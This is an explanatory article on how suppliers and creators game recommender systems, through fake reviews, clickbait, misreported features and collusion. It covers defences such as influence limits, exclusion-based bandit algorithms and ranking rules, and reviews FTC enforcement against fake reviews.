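Excluding every AI track is a blunt defense because it also affects people who upload AI music honestly. It also depends on detection software, since few listeners can identify AI music by ear. In a survey for Deezer, 97% of people failed to tell AI-generated songs from a human-made one. Deezer's detector works best on music from generators it has examples of, although the company reports progress on others. Deezer sells this technology, so it has some financial interest in the problem looking large.

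### Making raters earn their influence

Even if a platform later deletes fake ratings, reviews or plays, the supplier may already have gained weeks of extra sales. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami describe the influence limiter, a method they introduced in 2007 that caps the damage in advance.

The system gives each rater a small starting allowance, then adjusts it according to how useful their ratings have been to you. When someone rates an item, the system limits how far the rating can move its prediction for you, so that the most harm the move could do is no greater than that rater's allowance. If you later rate the item, the system checks whether the move made its prediction better or worse, and adds the improvement to the rater's allowance or subtracts the harm.

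Here is an example with invented numbers. The system predicts the chance that you will like an item, and its error is the squared gap between that prediction and the outcome (1 if you like the item, 0 if you don't). A new rater has an allowance of 0.01. The system starts at 50% for each of several items, and the new rater's rating would raise that to 90%. If you disliked the item, the error would be 0.81 instead of 0.25. That harm of 0.56 far exceeds the allowance, so the system raises its prediction only to 51%. The table shows how the new rater's influence grows if you like every item.

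| The newcomer's rating | Allowance beforehand | Prediction after the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.01 | 51% |
| 2nd | 0.02 | 52% |
| 4th | 0.07 | 57% |
| 6th | 0.25 | 71% |
| 7th | 0.41 | 81% |
| 8th | 0.63 | 90% |

No rater can do more harm than the good they have already done plus 0.01. A supplier with 100 fake accounts can therefore do you a net harm of at most 1, however many items the accounts rate. A harm of 1 is equivalent to one completely confident prediction turning out wrong. Copying other people's ratings earns the accounts little credit, because raters get credit only for moving the prediction, and the earlier ratings have already moved it.

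This protection also discards useful information from honest newcomers. In the example, the newcomer was right from the start, but the system made little use of the first few ratings. If the starting allowance were half as large, the newcomer would need one more correct rating to reach full influence. In general, the information discarded from each honest rater grows at most with the logarithm of *n*/*c*, where *n* is the number of fake accounts the system has to withstand and *c* is the total harm allowed. Resnick and Sami proved that any method with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard an amount that grows at the same rate, because a well-informed newcomer is hard to tell from someone guessing at random until the newcomer has rated many items. Therefore, no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts.

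The guarantee has other gaps. It limits net harm, so a supplier could rate a hundred other products honestly and use the credit to promote its own. It also counts only a rating's immediate effect on a prediction, not its effect on later ones. You have to rate a fair number of items before the system can assess other raters, which is more realistic for films than for vacuum cleaners. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a later method for communities whose members deal directly with one another. It limits the damage from each malicious member, and the worst-case harm to an honest user does not depend on how many users there are.

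### The Federal Trade Commission's rule

Buying fake reviews was already unlawful in the United States when He and colleagues did their study. A rule that took effect in October 2024 lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, seek penalties of more than $53,000 per violation. As National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) explains, the rule forbids six practices:

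- writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or haven't used the product, or that misrepresent the reviewer's experience
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, or that they are negative
- reviews by company insiders who don't disclose the connection
- company-run review sites that pose as independent
- suppressing negative reviews through intimidation, or presenting a selection of reviews as if it were all of them
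- misusing fake signs of popularity, such as followers, likes and views

The refunds in the Facebook groups would break the ban on paying for positive reviews, even if the reviewer had used the product and liked it. The rule also covers AI-generated reviews and star ratings without text, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026).

Enforcement started slowly. By December 2025 the FTC had sent ten warning letters and alleged a violation in one case, against Growth Cave, a seller of business opportunities, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). In April 2026 it announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement sold as a way to make children taller. The FTC alleged that they offered customers incentives for five-star reviews and had employees post fake ones. In May the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, accusing it of inventing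 local repair businesses and posting five-star reviews for them.

That October the FTC also sued the operators of a government impersonation scheme, partly over fake reviews. In November the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC claims, including one that it had suppressed negative reviews, Newsroom America reported.

These cases are very few compared with the roughly 13,000 requests a day in the Facebook groups in 2020, even allowing for duplicates. Many of the sellers may also be out of reach. When He and colleagues could trace a product's seller, the seller was in China 84% of the time.

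### Detecting reviews that AI writes

The FTC has been less willing to act against the makers of AI writing tools. In 2024 it banned Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce reviews, from offering any service that generates them. According to Mondaq, the FTC later withdrew the order after deciding that its complaint did not meet legal requirements and that the ban unduly burdened AI innovation.

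Language models have made poor English, one of the older clues to a fake review, less reliable. He and colleagues note that Amazon's filters were more likely to catch reviews by bots or by cheap foreign workers with limited English, whereas the Facebook groups supplied realistic ones from American customers. A model can now write a fluent, detailed review for almost nothing. Honest customers use these tools too, so even a perfect detector of AI writing would not show which reviews were fake.

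But on Amazon, writing was never the main expense of a fake review. Most of the $19 in the earlier example is the cost of the product, and a fake reviewer still needs a purchase and an account with a plausible history. Amazon can look for suspicious patterns in purchases and accounts however well the review is written. Its deletions in the March 2020 purge were concentrated on particular reviewers and did not seem to target particular products. AI saves suppliers more where no purchase is needed, as with reviews on Google Maps or posts planted for AI search engines to find. Outsiders can't easily tell how well platforms are coping, because blocked reviews never become public.

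AI can also run the accounts. If it lets a supplier maintain ten times as many convincing fake accounts, an operator using the influence limiter would have to cut each newcomer's starting allowance to a tenth to keep the same guarantee. In the earlier example, an honest newcomer would then have to be right 11 times instead of seven before their next rating counted in full.

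## Recommenders that learn from clicks: exaggerated headlines and falling effort

Paid reviews put false opinions into a recommender's data, but genuine clicks can also mislead it, because the supplier writes the headline that attracts them. Learning from clicks also affects how hard creators work, since a good video benefits its creator later only if the recommender detects its quality and shows the creator's next videos more often. Researchers study both problems with bandit algorithms, which try options to learn which is best and see results only for the options they try.

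### How a bandit algorithm learns

The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to spend money to find out which is best. Similarly, a recommender shows one item in each round, records how the user responds, and learns nothing about the items it left out. If it always shows the item with the best record so far, it may never discover that a better item was just unlucky in its first few displays, but continuing to experiment means continuing to show people poor items.

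A common method, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus to each item's average result, with larger bonuses for items it has tried less often, and shows the item with the highest total. In the version that Kleine Buening and colleagues use, the bonus is √(2 ln *T* / *n*), where *T* is the total number of rounds and *n* is the number of times the learner has tried the item. Over 50,000 rounds, with results scored from 0 to 1, the bonus is 0.47 after 100 tries and 0.047 after 10,000.

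If the items never change, the regret of a good bandit algorithm grows roughly with √(*KT*), where *K* is the number of items and *T* is the number of rounds. Quadrupling the number of rounds only about doubles the regret, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero, which is why researchers call such algorithms "no-regret". If regret grows in proportion to *T* instead, the learner loses as much per round at the end as it did at the start.

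### Why the best supplier exaggerates

Kleine Buening and colleagues call their model of clickbait the strategic click-bandit. In it, suppliers want as many clicks as possible and choose their click rate, *s*, but can't change *m*, the value users find after clicking. The platform wants clicks on valuable items, but it also wants click rates to match that value. In the main example, the platform's payoff per display is *sm* − 5(*s* − *m*)². For an item with *m* = 0.8, three click rates compare as follows.

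| Click rate *s* | Value from clicks, *sm* | Penalty for mismatch | Platform's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.640 | 0 | 0.640 |
| 0.88 | 0.704 | 0.032 | 0.672 |
| 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.600 |

The platform's ideal click rate is 0.88, slightly above the item's value, because an attractive headline brings more people to a good item. At the supplier's preferred rate of 1, the platform loses 0.072 per display. That figure follows from Kleine Buening and colleagues' formula, although they put the loss at 0.1 or more. The argument works with either figure.

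The conflict depends on how heavily the platform penalizes a mismatch. If the penalty had a weight of 2 instead of 5, the ideal click rate for this item would be 1, and the platform and the supplier would want the same headline. The penalty also has to account for the disappointment of extra readers, because *m* stays at 0.8 however misleading the headline is. In the earlier two-article example, by contrast, the share of article A's readers who were satisfied fell from 80% to 44% when its publisher exaggerated.

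The platform needs more than better information about its suppliers. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this with two learners that have full information from the start. One is given every *m* and always shows the item with the highest *m*. The best supplier gets every display whatever its headline says, so it sets *s* to 1, and the platform loses 3,600 over 50,000 rounds.

The other learner also has every click rate, and it shows the item with the highest payoff. If the best supplier's closest rival has an *m* of 0.7, the most that rival can offer the platform is 0.515, at its own ideal click rate. The best supplier offers 0.600 even with a click rate of 1, so it exaggerates just as much and still wins every round.

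A closer rival would reduce the platform's loss. With an *m* of 0.78, the rival could offer 0.639, and the best supplier could not raise its click rate above about 0.96 without losing its place. The platform would then lose 0.033 per round, and the loss would disappear only if the rival were exactly as good. In all these cases the platform's loss grows in proportion to time. More data can't help, since both learners already have all the relevant information. The platform loses because they accept the best offer available, when they could make a supplier's place depend on a better one.

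### Excluding suppliers with suspicious click rates

UCB-S, the algorithm that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose, adds such a condition. In each round it shows the item with the highest optimistic estimate of *m*. It also keeps a range of plausible values for each supplier's click rate and *m*, and uses the range for *m* to work out which click rates could be ideal. If even the supplier's lowest plausible click rate is above all of these, UCB-S excludes the supplier permanently. It also excludes suppliers whose click rates are clearly too low.

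The ranges start wide and narrow slowly, so exclusion takes time. Over 50,000 rounds, a supplier with *m* = 0.8 and *s* = 1 would typically be displayed about 6,600 times before being excluded. If it kept its click rate to about 0.92, it could appear in all 50,000 rounds without giving UCB-S enough evidence to exclude it, and the platform would lose less than 0.01 per round. A supplier that chooses the ideal click rate has at most a 1 in 2.5 billion chance of being excluded by mistake.

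The platform can hurt itself by carrying out the threat, because the supplier it excludes may be its best one. If it excludes every supplier, UCB-S picks among them all at random for the remaining rounds.

In every equilibrium among the suppliers, the regret of UCB-S grows no faster than √(*KT* log *T*). Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general, since in some cases any learner's regret is at least about √(*KT*). The best supplier's click rate ends up very close to the ideal. Weaker suppliers can exaggerate more, roughly in proportion to how far their items fall short of the best one, because UCB-S shows them too rarely to collect much evidence against them. Their headlines do little harm because they are rarely shown.

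The researchers also simulated four suppliers, with values of *m* between 0.675 and 0.75, over 20 periods of 50,000 rounds. All four began with a click rate of 1, and after each period they adjusted it in whichever direction seemed likely to bring more clicks. Under ordinary UCB, their click rates all stayed close to 1. UCB-S did worse than ordinary UCB at first, because it excluded the exaggerating suppliers and then had to choose at random. As the suppliers adapted, its regret fell well below that of ordinary UCB, and the best supplier settled near the ideal click rate.

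### False product details

Many recommenders predict how well an item will suit a user from its features, such as its category or specifications. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea of exclusion to suppliers that misreport these features. In the paper's model, the learner predicts an item's value as a weighted sum of its features. A supplier can report false features in any round but can't change the value users actually get.

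A learner that treats these reports as true does badly even if it has the correct weights. In every equilibrium, suppliers report whatever gives them the best chance of selection, so they all look equally good to the learner, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

The researchers propose comparing what a supplier promised in its reports with what it delivered. If the promised total exceeds the delivered total by more than 2√(*n* ln *T*) after *n* displays, the learner permanently excludes the supplier. With *T* = 10,000 rounds, a supplier that promises 0.9 per display and delivers 0.7 would be excluded after about 920 displays. The rule is named "grim trigger" after a strategy in repeated games in which a player responds to cheating by never cooperating again.

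If the learner doesn't know the weights, false features also distort its estimates of them. The Optimistic Grim Trigger Mechanism (OptGTM) handles this without finding the true weights. It fits separate weights to each supplier's own reports and results, so a group of suppliers can't distort the standard for someone else. It then excludes a supplier if a cautious estimate of what the supplier promised exceeds a generous estimate of what it delivered. For this check, OptGTM uses the predictions it made at the time. The latest weights would hide the gap because OptGTM has already fitted them to the supplier's results.

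Honest reporting is close to an equilibrium under OptGTM. When suppliers are honest, OptGTM's regret grows roughly with *d*√(*KT*), where *d* is the number of features. The guarantee that covers every equilibrium is weaker by a factor of *K*². That factor is 25 with five suppliers and 10,000 with 100, so the guarantee is of little use for a large store. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that the factor is unnecessary.

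In a simulation with five suppliers, the standard algorithm LinUCB did better than OptGTM while the suppliers were honest. After the suppliers had adapted for 20 periods, LinUCB did almost as badly as choosing at random, while OptGTM did about as well as before. The suppliers still misreported their features under OptGTM but gained little from it.

The guarantees assume that suppliers never make themselves look worse than they are. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a supplier that violates this assumption. It is the best choice only half of the time, but by occasionally understating its value, it can produce the same record as one that is always the best choice.

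### Why creators stop making an effort

The suppliers considered so far have items of fixed value and change only how they present them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) studies creators who make a new item every round and choose how much effort to put into it. The platform chooses a creator before it knows the new item's quality, so it relies on past work. A creator earns 1 for each recommendation and pays *p*ᶜ to make an item of quality *p*, whether or not the platform recommends it. Creators discount future earnings by a factor *β* per round, so if *β* is 0.9, earnings in the next round are worth 90% as much as earnings now.

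Hu and colleagues first analyze a version of Hedge, a standard no-regret algorithm, that accounts for users' tastes. It keeps a running total of the quality of each creator's past work and favors creators with higher totals. The learning rate *η* controls how strongly it favors them. Typically, *η* falls over time in proportion to 1/√*t* at round *t*, so that recommendations become more stable as evidence accumulates. But this also means that each new good item affects future recommendations less than earlier ones did.

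Their first theorem says that, in any equilibrium, a creator's effort in round *t* is at most

[*η*ₜ₊₁(1 − *γ*) · *β*(1 − *β*ᵀ⁻ᵗ)/(1 − *β*)]^(1/(*c* − 1)),

where *γ* is the small share of recommendations that the platform makes at random. The reasoning is easiest to follow when costs are quadratic (*c* = 2), *γ* is close to zero and the end is far away. Making one item of quality *p*, instead of a worthless one, raises the creator's chance of selection in each later round by at most *ηp*. With *β* = 0.9, all later rounds together are worth nine of today's, so the creator gains at most 9*ηp*. The effort costs *p*², so it isn't worth making if *p* is more than 9*η*.

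If *η* is 1/√*t*, the limit on effort is about 0.9 at round 100, 0.09 at round 10,000 and 0.009 at round 1,000,000. At 0.09, the creator spends less than 1% of the value of a single recommendation.

These figures depend heavily on the creators' patience. If *β* were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the limit at round 10,000 would be about 0.99. Each creator posts one new item per round, so someone who posts daily would take 27 years to reach round 10,000. The most important factor is how quickly the platform responds to new work, and a platform that responded just as slowly in its first week would have the same problem.

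Hedge also uses the quality of every item, including those it didn't recommend. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for EXP3, a bandit algorithm that learns only from the items it shows, but the limit is much looser. With ten creators and the other figures unchanged, it is about 5.2 at round 10,000. They also show that no algorithm could get more than 3 for users from creators this impatient, so a limit of 5.2 adds no information. The limit for EXP3 falls to 0.3 only after about 900 million rounds. The theorem therefore shows that effort eventually disappears under EXP3 too, but not that this happens on any practical timescale.

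Creators who use AI tools may have another reason to put in less effort. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) considers creators whose tools draw on other people's published work, so a creator's good article also helps the creator's rivals. This can lead to low effort, unstable behavior or no equilibrium.

### Excluding creators for poor work

Hu and colleagues found that raising the learning rate, which seems the obvious solution, creates other problems, including that a simple equilibrium may not exist. Their alternative, PunishHedge, keeps the low learning rate and permanently excludes any creator whose work falls below a quality threshold even once.

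If the threshold is too high, creators will skip the work and accept exclusion. When *P* creators share the recommendations equally, the threshold has to be just under (*β*/*P*)^(1/*c*), which is 0.3 for ten creators with *β* = 0.9 and quadratic costs. A creator who meets a threshold of 0.3 earns 0.1 per round on average and spends 0.09, for a profit of 0.01. Skipping the work once would save 0.09 now but forfeit all future profits, which are also worth 9 × 0.01 = 0.09. A slightly lower threshold makes the work worthwhile, and creators keep their effort at that level in every round but the last.

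With 100 creators, however, the threshold drops to about 0.095, because each creator can expect only one recommendation in a hundred. This is hardly better than the limit of 0.09 under ordinary Hedge at round 10,000. A more elaborate algorithm, PunishUserUtility, reduces this problem by giving each creator its own standard and audience, so that creators can specialize in different tastes instead of competing for the same users.

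Platforms could also pay for good work. Zhu, Karimireddy and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning in a Creator Economy*, analyze a platform that learns what to pay creators while it learns what to recommend. If it pays them a share of the revenue from their content, its regret grows with *T*^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is about ten times the regret under √*T* growth over a million rounds. Paying for features of the content takes longer to learn, but it can eventually work better if the platform designs the payments well. Zhu and colleagues assume that what a creator produces depends only on the payment offered, which leaves out competition between creators.

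A platform may want to cut off weaker creators even if it isn't learning what users want. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) works out the most profitable way for an ad-funded platform to distribute attention. Creators below a certain level of ability get none, and those just above it get a substantial amount. To encourage good creators, the platform also shows some viewers content that isn't worth their time.

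### The conflict over learning speed

Slow learning discourages effort, but it also defends against gaming. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that learn from people who plan ahead. For example, a regular customer might refuse a price they would happily pay, so that the shop lowers it next time. If the shop waits *D* rounds before using what it has learned, the customer goes without the product now and gets the lower price only much later.

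If a customer's discount factor is 0.9 and the best result in any one round is worth 1, everything after a delay of D rounds is worth at most 0.9ᴰ/(1 − 0.9). With a delay of ten rounds, that could be as much as 3.5, so the delay gives no protection. With a delay of 50 rounds, it is at most about 0.05, so the customer won't give up more than that now to mislead the shop.

The same delay would remove most of a creator's motivation. If a recommender waited 50 rounds before responding to a good video, the creator would value the resulting recommendations at about half a percent of what immediate ones would be worth. Hu and colleagues note that delayed feedback therefore fails in their setting, where the aim is to encourage investment, whereas Haghtalab and colleagues want to discourage gaming.

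A real platform has to do both. When a creator's clicks go up, the cause might be better videos or more misleading thumbnails, and the platform has to decide how fast to respond before it knows which. PunishHedge avoids part of this conflict by changing rankings slowly but excluding creators immediately for poor work. Immediate exclusion is possible only because the algorithm has an error-free measure of every item's quality. UCB-S has to rely on clicks and noisy ratings, and in the earlier example it needed about 6,600 displays to exclude even the most extreme exaggerator. Hu and colleagues leave open how to make their punishing algorithms work with this kind of data.

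### When exclusion stops working

Permanent exclusion doesn't deter a supplier that can return under another name. With a new account, the exaggerator could get up to about 6,600 more displays, and UCB would give the account the largest possible bonus because it is untested. *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (2021) addresses a related trick, registering many copies of the same item. As Kleine Buening and colleagues describe it, the algorithm explores each supplier's items separately, which discourages suppliers from adding copies. The platform still has to know which accounts belong to the same supplier.

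Suppliers also have to know that they can be excluded. In the strategic click-bandit, the platform announces its algorithm before suppliers choose their click rates. The simulated suppliers had to learn by trial and error, but they started afresh in each of the 20 periods, so a supplier that UCB-S had excluded could try a milder headline in the next period. A real supplier that was permanently excluded could not try again. UCB-S depends on suppliers understanding how it works, whereas in the Kenyan experiment, publishing the rule made gaming worse.

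Suppliers in these models also commit in advance. In the strategic click-bandit, they choose one click rate for all rounds, and in Hu and colleagues' model, creators plan all their future work at the start. In practice, a publisher could build a good record with honest headlines and start exaggerating later, when new clicks would have less effect on that record. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open whether UCB-S would still work against suppliers that adapt as they go.

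Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins (2023) show in *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* that permanently dropping workers after one substandard result can leave a platform with almost nothing in the long run. This can happen even when all the workers are honest, if each task carries a small chance of error. PunishHedge has a similar rule. If ten creators each slipped by accident in 1% of rounds, it would take about 290 rounds on average to exclude all ten.

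Esmaeili and colleagues also show that under two standard algorithms, UCB and a simpler method that usually picks the best performer so far and occasionally picks at random, it is an equilibrium for the best workers to perform as well as they can. This requires that at least two workers can reach the top standard and that everyone knows what it is. The result is more hopeful than Hu and colleagues' mainly because these workers care as much about the distant future as about today, so a slow reward is still worth working for. By contrast, algorithms that test everyone for a while and then commit to a winner can fail badly, because the winner can stop trying once chosen.

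The workers in that model also can't see whom the platform selects, which prevents them from colluding. In *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017), suppliers decide how much of an item's value to pass on to the learner and keep the rest. The paper shows that for any algorithm that guarantees low regret against arbitrary behavior, there are cases in which the suppliers can collude to reach an approximate equilibrium that leaves the learner with almost nothing. The learner still has low regret by the usual measure, because every supplier's offer is equally poor.

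*Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2024) shows that suppliers can do this even if each exchanges information with only a few others. A supplier offers less when the algorithm is likely to choose it and more when it isn't, so they all get roughly equal turns. A supplier that falls too far behind starts offering full value, which deters the others from taking more than their share.

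One of Ben Yahmed and colleagues' simulations had ten suppliers. The best item was worth 0.9 and the second-best 0.85. If the suppliers took turns winning, the best one could keep almost 0.09 per round on average. To win every round, it would have to outbid the second-best supplier and could keep only about 0.05. Taking turns works only if the best supplier's lead is small enough, and the limit shrinks as the market grows, from 10% of the best item's value with ten suppliers to 1% with 100.

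## What competing creators make when a platform estimates users' tastes

The creators in the previous section chose how hard to work and how to present the result, but creators also choose what to make. A film studio can aim at everyone or only at horror fans, and the better choice depends on which films a recommender will show to whom. When many studios respond to the same estimates of what viewers like, those estimates influence which films get made.

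### Tastes and items as vectors

Many recommenders represent users and items as vectors and predict how much a user will like an item by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. Suppose the first number in each vector stands for mainstream content and the second for niche content. For a user with the taste (0.6, 0.8), a purely mainstream film, (1, 0), scores 0.6 and a purely niche one, (0, 1), scores 0.8. A film that blends the two in the user's own proportions, (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.

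Real systems use more numbers, and nobody decides in advance what each one means. A common method, matrix factorization, fits user and item vectors so that their products come close to the ratings in a table. Items that don't exist yet also correspond to points in the space of item vectors, so creators can aim for any point in it.

### When showing the best match stops being best

Search engines have long relied on the Probability Ranking Principle, which puts the document most likely to be relevant first. If the documents are fixed and all users value relevance in the same way, no other ranking serves users better. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) proved that other rankings can do better when authors change their documents to rank higher. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) argues that authors who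 aren't spammers also respond to rankings, so the effects of their incentives go well beyond the need to fight spam.

Ben Basat and colleagues measure the damage by dividing the highest total benefit users could get by the total they get in the worst equilibrium. Suppose two-thirds of searches are about topic A and one-third are about topic B, and two equally good publishers each write one page. If both write about A, each ranks first in half of those searches, or a third of all searches. Switching to B would also bring a third, so neither gains by switching. Users searching for B then find nothing, so the ratio is 1.5. No ranking rule can improve on that here, and best-match ranking remains optimal by this measure as long as each page covers one topic and publishers write equally well about every topic.

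It is no longer optimal when publishers have different strengths. In this example with invented numbers, the two topics are equally popular, and a publisher that ranks first earns the value its page gives readers.

| Value to readers | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Publisher 2 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Under best-match ranking, publisher 1 writes about A and always wins. Publisher 2 is left with B, and readers get 1.01 in total. They would get 1.97 if the publishers swapped topics. If the search engine instead tosses a coin whenever two pages on a topic are almost equally good, publisher 1 can expect only 0.50 from competing over A, so it moves to B and readers get 1.97. With two publishers, the ratio of the best possible total to what readers actually get can come arbitrarily close to 2 under best-match ranking, but a rule of this kind keeps it to 1.683 or less.

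Randomness can also help when one page can cover two topics. In the first example, a mixed page would lose searches for A to a page devoted to A and win only the searches for B. Those are a third of all searches, which is the share each publisher already gets by writing about A, so neither has a reason to write a mixed page. If the engine sometimes put the mixed page first in searches for A too, the ratio could fall from 1.5 to nearly 1, provided the mixed page serves readers almost as well as a dedicated one.

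### Competition that never settles

These comparisons assume that publishers reach an equilibrium, but they may not. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) found that under best-match ranking, publishers often fail to reach a pure equilibrium, in which each settles on a single document. The paper also showed that this instability harms users in the long run.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors to show how this can happen. Two providers each offer one of three items, and the system shows each user whichever of the two that user likes more.

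| Value to | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Item B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Item C | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

B wins two of the three users against A, C wins two against B, and A wins two against C. The provider that is behind can therefore always get ahead by switching items, and if both offer the same item, either can gain by switching to the one that beats it.

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that no rule for dividing up the displays can guarantee a pure equilibrium if it always shows something and meets four fairness conditions. The conditions are that the rule never shows users an item that is worthless to them, gives equally good items equal chances, treats each user separately, and shows a user's favorite item more often than the others.

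The Shapley mediator, a rule for choosing which item to show each user, sometimes shows nothing. For each user, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks at random among the items the user values at least that highly. Suppose a user values two items at 0.8 and 0.9. The better item appears 50% of the time and the other 40%, and the user sees neither in the remaining 10%. A slightly better item is therefore shown only slightly more often, whereas best-match ranking would show it every time. Under the Shapley mediator, providers who keep making changes that benefit themselves always reach an equilibrium.

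In one of the paper's examples, a provider can offer three users either an item that all of them like, worth 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 to them, or an item that only the second user likes, worth 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. A rival's item is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Under best-match ranking, the provider wins two users with the second item and only one with the first, so it chooses the second. The users get 2.0 in total, although the first item would have given them 2.6. Under the Shapley mediator, the provider can expect 1.6 displays from the first item and 0.7 from the second, so it chooses the first. The users get 2.145, even though the mediator sometimes shows them nothing.

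Users can lose an unlimited amount under the Shapley mediator in the worst case, but the same is true of best-match ranking. The mediator sometimes shows nothing, which is more acceptable for ads in an app than for a homepage, where someone whose best available item is worth 0.3 would see an empty page 70% of the time. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz calculate that if users are happiest seeing no ads, the best possible outcome is at most 1.76 times as good for them as the outcome under the mediator.

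### One genre for everyone, or one for each taste

The providers in these models choose from a short list of items or topics. In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022), creators can make any item, represented as a vector whose direction is its genre and whose length is its quality. Raising the quality makes the item more attractive to every user, while changing the genre attracts some users and puts off others. The recommender has every user's exact taste vector and shows each user the item whose vector has the largest inner product with it. A creator's profit is the number of users it wins minus the item's length raised to the power *β*.

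In this model, no creator can settle on a single item, because a rival with an equally attractive item could win by making it very slightly better. In equilibrium, creators therefore choose at random from a range of items. They specialize if that range includes more than one genre.

Whether creators specialize depends on *β*. Take two users with nothing in common, (1, 0) and (0, 1). An item worth 1 to one of them and nothing to the other has length 1 and costs 1. An item worth 1 to both is (1, 1), which has length 1.41. It costs 2 if *β* is 2, the same as two separate items, and 4 if *β* is 4, twice as much as two separate items. Creators all make the same blend when *β* is below 2 and specialize when it is above 2, however many creators there are.

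This threshold is higher when tastes are more similar. For two equally large groups whose tastes are separated by an angle *θ*, it is 2/(1 − cos *θ*), or 4 when the angle is 60 degrees. For tastes of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), it is 50, so creators would serve both groups with the same genre unless costs rose extremely steeply with quality.

The shared genre is the one that maximizes the product of all users' values. This favors compromise, since a genre worth nothing to one user would make the product zero. A shared genre leaves creators with no profit, because competition forces them to spend everything they earn on quality. When creators specialize, they compete less directly. With two creators, two users with nothing in common and a *β* of 4, each creator wins one user on average and spends 0.5. Specialization may give users content closer to their tastes but of lower quality, and Jagadeesan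 and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

They also applied the model to taste vectors for 943 MovieLens users, based on 100,000 ratings. If all creators made the same genre, it generally wouldn't match the users' average taste and would lean toward whichever features were cheaper to produce. As the researchers increased the number of features in each vector, the estimated threshold generally fell, so specialization became more likely. An engineer who chooses that number to improve predictions might therefore also affect how varied the content becomes. The ratings are real but the production costs are assumed, so the analysis can't show whether actual filmmakers are above or below the threshold. For computational reasons, the most direct estimates of the threshold used only 20 to 40 users at a time.

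### How errors in an estimate become targets

A real recommender has to estimate tastes from noisy ratings, and creators respond to the estimate. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, introduced earlier for its simulated markets, studies what happens when the estimate comes from ridge regression. This method looks for the taste vector *u* that minimizes

Σ(rating − *u·v*)² + *λ*‖*u*‖²,

where *v* is the vector of each rated item. The first part measures how badly *u* fits the ratings. The second is a penalty on the length of *u*, which keeps the estimate from following random errors too closely, and *λ* sets its strength.

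Suppose a catalog has nine purely mainstream items and one purely niche item, and a user with a true taste of (0.6, 0.8) rates all ten without error. The nine mainstream ratings are 0.6 and the niche rating is 0.8. With no penalty, ridge regression recovers the true taste. A penalty of 1 has the same effect as adding one imaginary item of each kind with a rating of zero:

- mainstream: (9 × 0.6 + 0)/(9 + 1) = 0.54
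- niche: (1 × 0.8 + 0)/(1 + 1) = 0.40

The mainstream estimate hardly changes because it is based on nine ratings, but the niche estimate falls by half. The recommender now predicts that the user prefers mainstream content, although the user actually prefers niche content.

The platform estimates this user's tastes as (0.54, 0.40), but the user actually wants (0.6, 0.8). A creator who makes exactly what the user wants gets a predicted score of 0.54 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.644. A rival who makes (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.672 and wins. Creators who tailor their work to the estimate therefore make more mainstream content, even though nobody has faked a rating or misdescribed an item.

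The next table gives the true value of what this niche fan and a mainstream fan with taste (0.8, 0.6) see. The values hold if ratings are error-free and creators who respond can match the estimated taste exactly.

| Penalty *λ* | Niche fan, fixed catalog | Niche fan, creators respond | Mainstream fan, fixed catalog | Mainstream fan, creators respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
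| 1 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Both users are better off when creators respond to the estimate, even a distorted one, because creators can make blends that the fixed catalog lacks. But when creators respond, the penalty also harms the mainstream fan, which it never did with the fixed catalog.

### Why the best penalty is smaller when creators respond

A penalty is useful because real ratings contain errors. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, a recommender without a penalty will wrongly infer that the mainstream fan prefers niche content about 17% of the time, because it has only one niche rating to work from. With a penalty of 1, it almost never makes this mistake. When the catalog is fixed, the recommender only has to identify which kind of item the user prefers, so a heavy penalty protects mainstream fans without making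 their recommendations worse. Once creators respond, the exact proportions in its estimate matter, because creators copy them.

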